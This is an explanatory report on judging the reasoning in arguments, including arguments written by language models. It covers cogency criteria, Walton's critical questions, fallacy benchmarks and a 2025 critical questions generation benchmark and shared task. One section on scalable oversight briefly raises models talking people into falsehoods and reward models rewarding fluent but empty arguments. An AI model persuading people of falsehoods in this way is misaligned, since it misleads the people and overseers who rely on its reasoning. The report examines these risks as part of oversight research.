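# Judging the reasoning in arguments written by language models

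## What does it mean to judge an argument's reasoning apart from its conclusion?

An argument is a conclusion together with the premises that someone offers in its support. Judging its reasoning means asking how well the premises support the conclusion, which is a different question from whether the conclusion is true. Logicians have studied how premises support conclusions since Aristotle. In the twentieth century, a separate field called argumentation theory developed to study the arguments people use in courts, newspapers and ordinary talk, which the formal logic of the time handled poorly. Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and agents, now write many arguments, such as why a patient should change medicine or why a piece of code is safe to run. People who act on these arguments often have no way to find out whether the conclusion is right except by judging the reasoning.

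### The parts of an argument

Suppose that a town is deciding when its schools should open, and a parent makes this case:

> Dr Lee, a sleep researcher, recommends a 10 a.m. start. Pupils who sleep longer get better marks. So our schools should open at 10.

This report calls it the school argument. The first two sentences are its premises, the last is its conclusion, and "so" marks the inference from premises to conclusion. Like most arguments outside textbooks, it also depends on premises the parent doesn't state: that pupils would spend the extra time asleep, that the sleep itself raises the marks, and that the gain justifies the trouble to bus companies and working parents.

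In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true. "All fish can sing, a trout is a fish, so a trout can sing" is valid but not sound. These are the standard definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021). By them, the school argument is invalid, because Lee may well recommend 10 o'clock and long sleepers may well get better marks, but opening at 10 could still be a mistake for this town.

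Hardly any everyday arguments pass that test, but it would be odd to call them all bad. Most are defeasible, which means that the premises give the conclusion real support, but new information can remove that support even if every premise is still true. Deductive entailment, by contrast, is monotonic. If A and B together entail C, then A, B and D also entail C, whatever D is. The school argument is defeasible. If we add the premise that pupils in the next town responded to a later start by going to bed later, the conclusion loses much of its support, even though nobody has shown that Lee or the figures on marks were wrong.

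Everyday arguments are like this because people rely on experts who are sometimes mistaken and on generalisations that have exceptions, and they usually have to decide before they have all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an early example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A claim that a contract exists can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of exceptional circumstances, and the judge has to rule on whatever facts the parties chose to present.

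Some logicians resist this picture and hold that every informal argument is deductively valid once its hidden assumptions are stated, a view known as natural language deductivism. The analyst adds a premise of the form "if the premises hold, then the conclusion holds". This makes the school argument valid, but few people would accept the new premise ("if Lee recommends a 10 a.m. start and long sleepers get better marks, our schools should open at 10") without asking for more support. Critics find the reconstruction artificial. The dispute makes little difference to someone who has to judge the argument, because the doubt they had about the inference is now a doubt about the added premise.

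When validity is too strict a standard, the most widely used alternative comes from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies reasoning in natural language. In a 1977 textbook, *Logical Self-Defense*, Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair asked for premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives the current definitions. A premise is acceptable if it is true or if there is another reason to accept it, for example that it is a reasonable assumption where nobody can be certain. It is relevant if it gives the conclusion any support. The premises are sufficient if they give enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion as true, likely or plausible. An argument that meets all three criteria is cogent, and from here on "good reasoning" means cogent reasoning.

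Applied to the school argument, the criteria find different faults in different places.

- **Acceptability.** Did Lee really recommend 10 a.m., and for schools like these? Do the figures on sleep and marks come from a decent study?
- **Relevance.** Lee's view counts for something if school hours fall within Lee's expertise. The link between sleep and marks counts only if a later start would in fact lengthen sleep.
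- **Sufficiency.** Both premises could be acceptable and relevant and still leave too much open. Pupils who sleep longer may simply come from quieter homes. Opening at 9 might bring most of the benefit at half the cost.

The first premise is also an appeal to expert opinion, one of the common patterns of reasoning that theorists call argumentation schemes, each with its own list of critical questions. The criteria don't specify how much support is enough, and a town choosing its school hours can reasonably accept less than a drug regulator would. Thirty years later, Blair reviewed criticisms of the criteria in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* and kept all three, but in "much-modified roles". Computational linguists have since divided argument quality more finely, into fifteen dimensions.

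### Four cases

Reasoning can be good or bad and a conclusion can be true or false, which gives four combinations. Calling a conclusion about what to do "true" is awkward, though. The rhetoric scholar Christian Kock holds that claims about action have no truth value at all. Jørgensen (2014), in *Rhetoric, Dialectic and Logic*, describes this position and disputes using it to set rhetoric apart. Here, "true" means that a 10 a.m. start would serve these schools better than the alternatives.

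| Reasoning | Conclusion | The school argument in this case | What a judge who checks only the conclusion misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | True | The parent adds a trial in similar schools, where a 10 a.m. start lengthened sleep and raised marks, and shows that the town can afford the change. The change works. | Why the answer was right, and so when to trust an argument of this kind again. |
| Good | False | The parent offers the same evidence. A month later the bus company fails, and the only replacement service reaches the schools at 8. | That the reasoning was as good as anyone could ask at the time. The judge marks it down for bad luck. |
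| Bad | True | The parent offers only the original two premises. Lee has studied nobody but adult shift workers, and the long sleepers owe their marks to quieter homes. Ten o'clock happens to suit the town anyway. | That the premises gave almost no support. The same words would have defended a wrong answer equally well. |
| Bad | False | The parent offers the same two premises with the same faults. Pupils go to bed later and sleep no longer than before. | Which step failed. The verdict is correct, but nobody learns how to repair the argument. |

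An argument can be well reasoned and still have a false conclusion only because cogency is a weaker standard than soundness. A sound argument cannot have a false conclusion, so in mathematics a false theorem proves that there is a mistake in the proof or its assumptions. But the failure of a school timetable does not prove that there was a mistake in the argument for it. Even in mathematics, a true conclusion does not guarantee good reasoning, since a hopeless proof can end in a true theorem.

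A conclusion is still some evidence about the reasoning behind it, and a calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how much. Say that half the arguments a judge sees are well reasoned, that good reasoning reaches a true conclusion nine times in ten, and that bad reasoning does so five times in ten, as guessing would on a yes-or-no question. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an argument with a true conclusion is well reasoned is

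(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64.

So learning that the conclusion is true raises the judge's confidence in the reasoning only from 50% to 64%. Learning that it is false has a larger effect, lowering that confidence to about 17%. The evidence adds up over many arguments from one source, so a good track record is worth having, but someone has to be able to check the conclusions to compile one.

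Research on language models has arrived at the same four boxes. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) crosses correct or incorrect reasoning with a correct or incorrect final answer, and then defines the target for a checker who has no answer key:

F = 1[R is credible] × 1[R ⊨ A].

Here R is the model's written working on a problem, A is its answer, and each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 only when the working deserves belief and supports the answer. This is close to the informal logicians' standard, since the first factor covers acceptability and the second covers the inference, but the entailment sign suits formal problems better than arguments about school timetables.

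*ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps the long intermediate text that reasoning models write before they answer as a network of connected steps. Of the erroneous steps, 14.4% carried through to a wrong final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct one, and 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, particularly where the model had backtracked and abandoned that line. Abandoned errors don't harm an argument. The 6.0% matter here because the model used a faulty step as a premise and still answered correctly, so checking only the answer would have missed the error. This intermediate text is not quite an argument in the sense above, because the model does not write it to convince a reader, but an argument can also reach a correct conclusion through a faulty step.

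A judge's verdict on a proof is also a conclusion, and the judge may reach it for poor reasons. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but significantly worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that final-answer accuracy is not a sufficient measure of reasoning, because it gives little help in finding what went wrong in a particular solution. People have a related weakness called belief bias, the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable.

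### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

An argument can be judged on more than its cogency. Theorists commonly distinguish three perspectives, with roots in Aristotle. From the logical perspective, the school argument succeeds if its premises make it rational to accept the conclusion. From the rhetorical perspective, it succeeds if it persuades the school board. From the dialectical perspective, the argument is a turn in an exchange, and it succeeds if the parent has dealt with the objections, such as the one about the buses. The communication scholar Joseph Wenzel distinguished the perspectives by whether they treat argumentation as a product (logic), a process (rhetoric) or a procedure (dialectic).

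The philosopher Daniel Cohen holds that arguments "can succeed or fail in three separate ways", so how well an argument does on logic, dialectic or rhetoric has no consequence for the other two. Blair (2002), in *The Relationships Among Logic, Dialectic And Rhetoric*, accepts only part of this view. He argues that logic and dialectic depend on each other, because grounds that leave a legitimate objection unanswered do not adequately support a disputed claim, and an illogical reply does not answer an objection. The first of these points also appears in formal work on argument. Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, explains that argumentation logics formalise the idea that an argument warrants its conclusion only if someone can defend it against counterarguments.

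Blair finds no necessary connection between how cogent an argument is and how well it persuades. In Shakespeare's play, Mark Antony wins the crowd over Caesar's body by keeping its attention on Caesar's generosity and away from his ambition, so the obvious objection never comes up. A careful argument that works through every objection, on the other hand, may bore its audience or make people suspect that the speaker is trying to make a weak case look strong. Whether cogent arguments also tend to persuade is therefore an empirical question.

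According to Blair, when logical, dialectical and rhetorical standards conflict, which should take priority depends on who is asking and why. A defence lawyer should give the client the most persuasive case available, even if it has logical gaps, because exposing them is the prosecution's job. Reviewers for a philosophy journal will forgive clumsy prose but not a bad inference. Someone deciding whether to believe a conclusion based on the reasons given for it should use logical and dialectical standards, and attend to rhetoric mainly to avoid being swayed by it. A person reviewing a model's argument is nearly always making this kind of decision.

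Johnson, in *Revisiting the Logical/Dialectical/Rhetorical Triumvirate*, questions both the threefold division and Wenzel's basis for it. Jørgensen calls the search for one essential difference a wild-goose chase, since each field contains many rival approaches and they overlap. She may well be right about the academic fields, but the narrower distinction between how well premises support a conclusion and how much an argument persuades its readers still holds, and it is the one that matters for judging models.

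### The view that a good argument is one that convinces

That narrower distinction also has opponents. Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca argued in *La nouvelle rhétorique* (1958) that all argumentation is "relative to the audience to be influenced". In their view, a good argument is one that wins the assent of a suitable audience.

How good an argument is may depend partly on its audience. An argument has to start from premises that somebody accepts, which is why informal logicians require premises to be acceptable and not just true. Policy questions often can't be settled by proof, only argued with reasons that persuade some people more than others. Standards of good argument also have a social history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the argumentation scholar Tempest Henning showing that outsiders tend to hear argumentative practices common among African Americans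 as hostile or irrational, and the entry connects that disdain with the group's lower social standing.

The theory then depends on which audiences count as "suitable". If any audience will do, a fallacy that persuades the school board is a good argument, and there are no grounds to object when a model talks people into a falsehood. To avoid this, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca set above particular audiences a "universal audience", an ideal that stands for shared standards of legitimate argument. But to find out whether that audience would accept the school argument, one has to ask whether Lee is the right kind of expert and whether the link between sleep and marks is causal, so applying either theory means asking much the same questions. The two theories differ only when real audiences judge the argument, and real audiences are the ones models learn from.

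The evidence on how well real audiences judge arguments is mixed. Laboratory experiments suggest that good arguments often sway people. Outside the laboratory, according to the same encyclopedia entry, most people are not very good at spotting fallacies, especially when an argument supports what they already believe or concerns a topic they know little about.

### When the argument is all the judge has

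In the oversight of advanced AI, the judge normally knows little about the topic. Nobody needs to rely on a model's reasons when a program can run the code or check the sum, but much of what models now do cannot be checked this way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) observes that even a human expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output of an autonomous agent directly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents can act faster than a person can review them and can work outside the reviewer's expertise. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), following Bowman and colleagues, defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

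The school board faces the same problem on a small scale. It cannot look up whether a 10 a.m. start will work, but it can examine the recommendation, the correlation and the inference it was given. Some oversight methods are explicitly based on this kind of examination. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a model is in use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In that setting, there is no opponent to raise the objection about the buses.

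Judgements like these also shape the models themselves. In preference training, the best-known form of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale, developers also use language models to rate or compare texts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) warns against taking the reliability of these model judges for granted. Even a consistent judge can be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges and found that those that gave the same verdict on repeated runs were often severely biased by the position of the texts they compared.

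People cannot rate every output during preference training, so developers commonly use a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings and scores outputs in people's place. Someone who knows nothing about sleep research or bus timetables might rate the school argument highly because it is cogent, because it reads well, or because 10 o'clock sounds like a pleasant time to start the day. The reward model receives the same rating in each case, without the reason for it.

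## How do critical questions test an argument, and can machines ask good ones?

A school board member who knows nothing about sleep research can still ask sensible questions about the school argument, such as whether Dr Lee has studied teenagers or whether other researchers agree. These questions come to mind easily because people often appeal to experts, and such appeals go wrong in a few familiar ways. The appeal to expert opinion is one of many argumentation schemes that the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued, each with critical questions that test its weak points. Aristotle's topics had served a similar purpose earlier, and Arthur Hastings was the first to attach critical questions to schemes, in a 1963 dissertation. Walton's 1996 book covered about thirty schemes, according to *Walton’s Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998), a critique of the book. The catalogue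 he published in 2008 with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno has about sixty, according to *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents' decisions.

A scheme is a template with blanks for the particulars. An argument that fits the template gives its conclusion provisional support, so a listener with no reason for doubt can accept the conclusion for now. Each critical question identifies one way this support can fail.

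### Argument from expert opinion

The standard version of this scheme has two premises and a cautious conclusion:

> E is an expert in field F, and claim A belongs to F. E asserts that A is true. So A is plausibly true.

In the school argument, E is Lee, F is sleep research, and A is the claim that these schools should open at 10. Walton attached six critical questions to the scheme. The table gives each one in plain words, with invented answers for Lee's case.

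| Critical question | An answer that defeats the appeal to Lee | An answer that only weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is E as an expert? | Lee has no research training and sells mattresses. | Lee has a doctorate but has published only one study. |
| Does A fall within E's field? | Lee has studied nobody but adult shift workers. | Lee studies teenagers' sleep but knows little about timetables. |
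| What exactly did E say, and does it imply A? | Lee was talking about universities. | Lee advised "some time after 9". |
| Is E honest and unbiased? | Lee made up the data in an earlier study. | A firm that runs breakfast clubs pays for some of Lee's research. |
| Do other experts agree? | Nearly everyone else who has studied the matter advises against 10 a.m. | Most favour a later start but prefer 9. |
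| Does E's claim rest on evidence? | Lee was guessing when a reporter rang. | Lee relied on one small trial. |

Lee's word no longer supports the conclusion if the board learns that Lee was guessing. If the board instead learns that Lee relied on one small trial, some support remains, and the board has to decide whether it is enough. The scheme has no weights for that decision, and several mild weaknesses together may undermine the argument as much as a single fatal one.

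Discrediting Lee's opinion does not show that a 10 o'clock start is a bad idea. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished undercutters, which attack the inference from premises to conclusion, from rebuttals, which are arguments against the conclusion. The news that Lee was guessing is an undercutter, because it removes the support Lee's opinion gave the proposal without giving the board a reason to reject it. A trial in which a 10 a.m. start lowered marks would be a rebuttal, and it would count against the proposal even if Lee's credentials were perfect. Disagreement among experts can also be a rebuttal, because the other experts' advice is an argument from expert opinion for the opposite conclusion.

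The premise about sleep and marks belongs to a different scheme, argument from correlation to cause. The main question for this scheme is whether something else, such as a quiet home, explains both. If the link disappears when the board compares pupils from similar homes, the premise no longer supports the conclusion. If the link shrinks by half, the premise still supports the conclusion, but less strongly.

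Since the argument recommends an action, it is also a piece of practical reasoning, which goes from a goal to a means of reaching it. Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, give five questions for this scheme:

1. Are there other means of reaching the goal?
2. Is the chosen means the best one, or at least an acceptable one?
3. Is it possible to carry it out?
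4. Does it have bad side effects?
5. Does the person have other goals that conflict with this one?

If no bus company can serve a 10 o'clock start, the proposal fails on the third question. If football practice would end in the dark in December, the proposal has a drawback, but better marks might outweigh that.

Lee can't help with most of these, because Lee's expertise covers how long pupils sleep and perhaps how sleep affects learning, but not buses or parents' working hours. Appeals to experts often contain a hidden step like this, from a finding inside the expert's field to a recommendation that goes beyond it. Someone who takes the question about Lee's field seriously will notice the step and go on to the questions about practical reasoning.

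### Does asking a question shift the burden of proof?

If a board member asks whether Lee is biased but offers no evidence of bias, it is not obvious whether the parent's argument fails until the parent shows that Lee is honest. Walton thought in 1996 that it did, writing that an appropriate critical question "shifts the burden of proof back onto the side of the proponent". The asker had no burden of proof, because people were thought to owe a defence of their assertions but not of their questions.

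This makes objecting very easy. A hostile board member could hold up any proposal by reading out the list. In work published in 2003 and 2004, Walton, Reed and Henry Prakken therefore treated critical questions differently according to what they are about. Some concern an assumption the argument already depends on, such as that Lee had evidence. Anyone may ask these, and the parent has to reply. Others amount to an accusation, such as that Lee is biased, and the asker must support these before they count against the argument. Later computer models of legal argument include this distinction, so the burden of proof for each premise can fall on either side.

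Walton and Godden tried the same test on practical reasoning, but it did not separate the questions that give the asker a burden from those that don't. All five correspond to premises that the arguer has already stated, which suggests that the asker never has a burden, yet a person can use any of them to object. They concluded that the burden depends on how someone asks. In the weak sense, a person who asks "Are there other ways to raise marks?" only wants more information. The parent can restore the argument by replying, "None that I can think of. Can you?" Even without evidence, the question may still weaken the argument if it makes the parent realise that they forgot an option. In the strong sense, a person who asks the same question implies that there is a better way and then has to name one, such as opening at 9.

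Under their rule, once the parent has replied, the asker must show that the reply is inadequate. That seems fair between two people with the same access to the facts, but it is harder on a judge who knows little. A board that knows nothing about sleep research may be unable to show what is wrong with a fluent but empty reply. According to the same paper, in some settings, such as law, an unchallenged argument permits people to accept its conclusion without requiring them to. A jury can raise no objection to an argument and remain unconvinced. The board can do the same, so losing the exchange does not oblige it to open the schools at 10.

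Theorists also disagree about how much authority the lists have. J. Anthony Blair wrote in 2000 that an argument is cogent only if its critical questions have appropriate answers, which makes the list a standard. Walton and Reed compared it to a memory aid for finding weak points. Walton and Godden take a position in between, that an arguer has to answer whatever questions people raise but does not have to go through the whole list in advance. Good answers to every question on the list are not sufficient, because the argument is still defeasible and the list may leave out something that matters in a particular case.

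Godden and Walton (2007) later grounded critical questions in relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, the three criteria for cogency. In Lee's case, asking what Lee said tests whether a premise is acceptable, asking about Lee's field tests relevance, and asking about other experts tests whether Lee's word is sufficient. On this view, a scheme's critical questions list the ways arguments of that kind usually fall short of these criteria. Some philosophers, however, judge arguments by whether the premises justify believing the conclusion, and by that standard they consider many of the schemes fallacious as they stand.

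### Fallacies and the trouble with detecting them

Walton and Godden argue that the appeal to authority often does give its conclusion provisional support, as do many other common forms of defeasible argument that textbooks long treated as fallacies. They think it is better to ask when a particular use of the scheme goes wrong. Citing a sleep researcher about sleep is reasonable, but citing a famous footballer about sleep is a fallacy, because the critical question about the expert's field has no good answer. Many other fallacies are also faulty uses of a reasonable type of argument. A hasty causal claim is an argument from correlation to cause with no answer to the question about other explanations, and a slippery slope is an argument from consequences whose steps are unlikely to follow one another. Some fallacies, such as using a word in two senses or making a formal error in logic, don't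 fit this account.

If this is right, detecting a fallacy takes more than recognising a pattern of words. The sentence "Dr Lee, a sleep researcher, recommends a 10 a.m. start" reads the same whether Lee ran ten trials or none. A program given only the text can identify the appeal to an expert, but may be unable to assess whether the appeal is a good one.

Benchmarks for fallacy detection mostly fail to separate these abilities. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) point out that a detector has to decide whether an argument is fallacious as well as name the fallacy. To test that decision, a benchmark needs good arguments that use the same scheme as the fallacious ones, such as a sound appeal to an expert alongside a bad one. The four benchmarks they examined contain almost none. When they gave a classifier good arguments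 of this kind, it labelled them as the fallacy. When the good arguments used a different scheme, it gave the label that goes with that scheme 85.9% of the time and the label of the original fallacy 0.4% of the time. The classifier was very good at recognising schemes, but it treated a recognised scheme as a fallacy. Such a tool would flag the school argument as an appeal to authority however strong Lee's evidence was.

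The classifier also failed to detect some fallacies. When it misclassified a fallacious argument in the benchmarks' own test sets, it usually put the argument in the "none" class rather than under another fallacy. Singh and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust a published false-positive rate without first checking that the benchmark's "valid" class contains good arguments with matching schemes.

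General-purpose language models did poorly in earlier work. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) cites two 2023 studies. Models failed to detect fallacies in one, by Ramon Ruiz-Dolz and John Lawrence, and were easily convinced by fallacious arguments in the other, by Amirreza Payandeh and colleagues. Both studies tested models that are now about three years old. A higher score from a newer model would mean little without the control that Singh and colleagues ask for.

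### Questions from theory and questions from models

Calling an argument fallacious requires knowledge, and a model's knowledge may be missing, outdated or made up. Calvo Figueras and Agerri therefore proposed an easier task called critical questions generation. The model reads an argumentative text and, without needing to know the answers, writes the questions a reader would need to ask before accepting its arguments.

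Their first study compared critical questions built from theory with questions written by language models. It used 21 speeches from the 2016 US election debates and *The Moral Maze*, a BBC radio programme. Other researchers had already labelled the argumentation schemes in these speeches. For the theory-based set, annotators filled the blanks in Walton's templates with words from each speech. About 39% of the results needed grammatical repairs, and the final set had 129 questions. For the other set, the researchers prompted Llama-2-13B and Zephyr-13B, two open models of the time, which together wrote 495 questions.

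Many of the model-written questions were useless because they introduced topics the speaker had not mentioned, attacked a position the speaker did not hold, or were vague enough to fit any text, such as "What assumptions is the argument making?" After removing these, the researchers had 308 of the original 495 questions. They linked each one to a labelled argument where they could, then asked whether an answer could make that argument less acceptable. Only 137 questions, or 28% of the original set, passed every step. The true share of good questions may be higher, because the researchers set aside any question that did not match a labelled argument without checking whether it was good.

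Defining "critical question" in the prompt lowered the share of relevant questions from 81% to 71% for Llama-2 and from 68% to 29% for Zephyr. The definition roughly halved the number of questions that attacked the wrong position, but it also led the models to ask vague questions.

The questions that survived differed in kind from the theoretical ones:

| What the question is about | From theory (129) | From models (207) |
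|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a claim | 24.0% | 26.6% |
| Relation between premises and conclusion | 27.1% | 20.8% |
| Consequences | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Definition of a term | 0% | 16.4% |
| Exceptions | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| The source of a claim | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Alternatives | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Other | 4.7% | 9.7% |

The 207 is larger than 137 because one question can apply to several arguments. Only 52 of the 207 had a counterpart among the theoretical questions, and the researchers concluded that the two methods complement each other. Walton's lists contain no requests for definitions, although it's often sensible to ask what a speaker means. The models rarely generated questions about exceptions or sources. For the school argument, the same pattern would produce questions about what counts as "longer" sleep and few about who pays for Lee's research. The sample is small, and the percentages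 for theory depend on which schemes happened to occur in the 21 speeches.

### The 2025 benchmark

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, turned the pilot into a full dataset. It contains 220 texts from debates and online forums, on subjects from presidential politics to airline policy, with 4,976 questions written either from Walton's templates or by the model Llama-3-70B. Journalists and fact-checkers who specialise in misinformation gave each question one of three labels:

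- **Useful:** the answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text.
- **Unhelpful:** the question is valid, but its answer is unlikely to challenge any of the arguments.
- **Invalid:** the question can't challenge any argument in the text, for example because it is off the subject, rests on faulty reasoning, or only tests whether the reader understood the text.

One speaker says that money stopped flowing into industry in the developed world because an older form of capitalism was not producing "sufficient surpluses". Asking how one would measure a sufficient surplus is useful, because the argument depends on it. Asking for a definition of "the developed world" is unhelpful, because little in the argument depends on that. Asking whether the speaker supports socialist policies is invalid, because the speaker never mentioned them.

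Even specialists found the labels hard to apply. Two annotators labelled 250 questions in each of three trial rounds, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.19 in the first round and 0.26 in the second. It rose to 0.54, a moderate level, in the third round, when the annotators had to give a reason for every label other than "useful".

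A question is useful if a possible answer could weaken the argument, even if the actual answer doesn't. For example, "Has Lee studied teenagers?" is useful whether or not Lee has studied them. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model asks questions, and a model could get a perfect score when all the arguments it questions are excellent. Testing whether an argument holds up also requires someone to answer the question and someone to assess the answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests models' own moral reasoning this way.

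Each system has to produce exactly three questions per text and gets a third of a point for each useful one. Scoring by hand is slow, so a program compares each new question with the questions that people have already labelled. It turns every question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the closest match:

label(N) = label(R*) if cos(R*, N) > 0.65; otherwise N is unmatched.

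Here N is the new question, R* is the labelled question closest to it, and cos is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is near 1 when the two questions have similar meanings. Calvo Figueras and Agerri also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3 12B to find the matches. Letting models assign the labels directly, without labelled questions for comparison, did not work. Their agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1, and changing the prompt, adding examples and fine-tuning hardly helped.

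Eleven models each ran three times on the 34 texts in the test set, always with the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of questions counted as useful under each matching method.

| Model | Vector matching | Claude matching | Gemma matching | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.2 | 50.3 | 62.4 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 52.9 | 58.2 | 54.5 |
| o4-mini | 53.3 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
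| Gemma 2 27B | 53.3 | 51.6 | 57.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.9 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.7 | 47.2 | 53.3 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.9 | 47.7 | 55.6 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 47.8 | 48.7 | 57.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 42.3 | 55.1 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 44.9 | 36.2 | 50.7 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.3 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 43.4 |

The order of the top models is uncertain, because a different model ranks first under each of the three matching methods and scores often varied by several points between runs. The gap between the small models at the bottom and the rest is more convincing. All eleven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the table is better evidence about the task than about what current models can do.

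The scores are also probably too low, because the program counts an unmatched question as not useful, even if it is a good question that nobody had thought of before. The *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, run by HiTZ, the research centre at the University of the Basque Country where the benchmark originated, similarly treats unmatched questions as invalid. This rule will underrate models more as they get better at finding unusual weaknesses.

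Formulaic questions, however, can score well. Half of the questions from the Qwen2.5 models followed one of two templates, asking either how the speaker addresses some related matter or what evidence the speaker gives for some claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked for evidence in a similar way. The larger Qwen model and Claude still scored much better than the small Qwen model because they chose better claims to put in the template. Choosing well takes skill, because it requires recognizing which claim the argument depends on. But someone who asks only for evidence will miss the questions about exceptions and bias that make Walton's lists valuable.

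### The 2025 shared task

In February 2025, the organisers of a workshop on argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments from text, opened the benchmark to competitors. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes the results from the thirteen teams that submitted them. For each team's best entry, people labelled the questions that the program could not match, so these scores are more trustworthy than purely automatic ones. The winner, a team from the research institute ELLIS Alicante, scored 67.6%. The next three teams scored 62.7%, 59.8% and 58.8%, and the last scored 38.2%. As baselines, the organisers prompted two models without any added components. Gemma 2 9B scored 52.9%, and the much larger Qwen2.5 72B scored 44.1%.

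The test set has 34 texts, so each team had to submit 102 questions. The winner's score corresponds to 69 useful questions, only five more than the runner-up's 64, while the better baseline had 54. Hand-labelling decided the result. The automatic score had put the winner at 50.0%, well behind the runner-up at 61.8%, but people then found 18 more useful questions among the winner's that the program had failed to match. Calvo Figueras and colleagues suspect that the task's scoring also undervalued the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which produced noticeably more unmatched questions than other models, though nobody has checked enough of these questions to be sure.

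Three of the four best teams gave their models information about argumentation schemes, which tended to make the questions more useful but less varied. Two other teams tried schemes and dropped them because the gain was too small. One of these two found that its questions had become rigid and repetitive.

The systems' errors often came from misreading who was arguing for what. In one text, the debate moderator, Lester Holt, accuses Donald Trump of telling a falsehood for years. The systems were supposed to question Holt's argument, but many wrote questions for Trump that took Holt's side. In another, Hillary Clinton defends her record on a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems invented the missing detail. The first kind of mistake would be serious in a tool for checking arguments, because the questions sound critical but don't test the argument the reader is looking at.

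### Generating questions and choosing among them

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which has two steps. First, one model, the Questioner, writes eight candidate questions, four with the relevant schemes in its instructions and four without. Then a second model, the Judge, picks the best three. The Judge's instructions include the hint that a point repeated by several candidates is probably important.

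The team developed the method with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B as the Questioner and Gemma 2 9B as the Judge. In one experiment, 57.7% of the selected questions were useful when neither model saw the schemes and 56.5% when both did. Combining candidates from the two kinds of prompt raised the figure to 62.4%, and 81% of the questions the Judge then chose came from the prompt with schemes. The combined pool was larger, which might explain some of the gain, but generating more candidates per prompt did not help in a separate test. The paper's abstract describes a pair of small open models, but the winning entry used GPT-4o in both roles. By automatic scoring, the small models reached 36.3% on the test set and GPT-4o reached 50.0%.

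At least for these models, generating good critical questions was much easier than telling them apart from poor ones. When the team picked three of the Questioner's eight candidates at random, 55.9% were useful, compared with 59.3% when Gemma 2 was the Judge. An oracle, a selection procedure that could see the labels, reached 93.5%. So the Questioner had written three useful questions for almost every text, but the Judge chose useful ones only slightly more often than random selection did.

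Other entries ran into the same difficulty. El Baff, Opitz and Diallo (2025), in *CriticalBrew at CQs-Gen 2025*, had up to three copies of a model propose questions and revise them after reading one another's. On the validation set, the best arrangement of Mistral Small 24B scored 78%, against 73% for the model working alone. The team then compared four ways of choosing the final three questions, from a single prompt to separate scores for each quality criterion, but the choice made no real difference. Their score dropped to 55% on the test set, probably because the benchmark's designers had put the texts with the most even mix of labels there. Only 43% of the labelled questions in the test set are useful, compared with 67% in the validation set. Another team had two models debate whether a question was useful while a third decided, and this worked less well than asking one model.

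*IntelliAsk* (2026) reports a similar problem with critical questions about research. Leading closed models predicted poorly how people would rate such questions, so the researchers trained a reward model on human preferences. Fine-tuning the question-writing model on examples had not improved it, so they used reinforcement learning with that reward model instead. Because the reward is based on human preferences, the result depends on the raters' sense of what would expose a weak argument.

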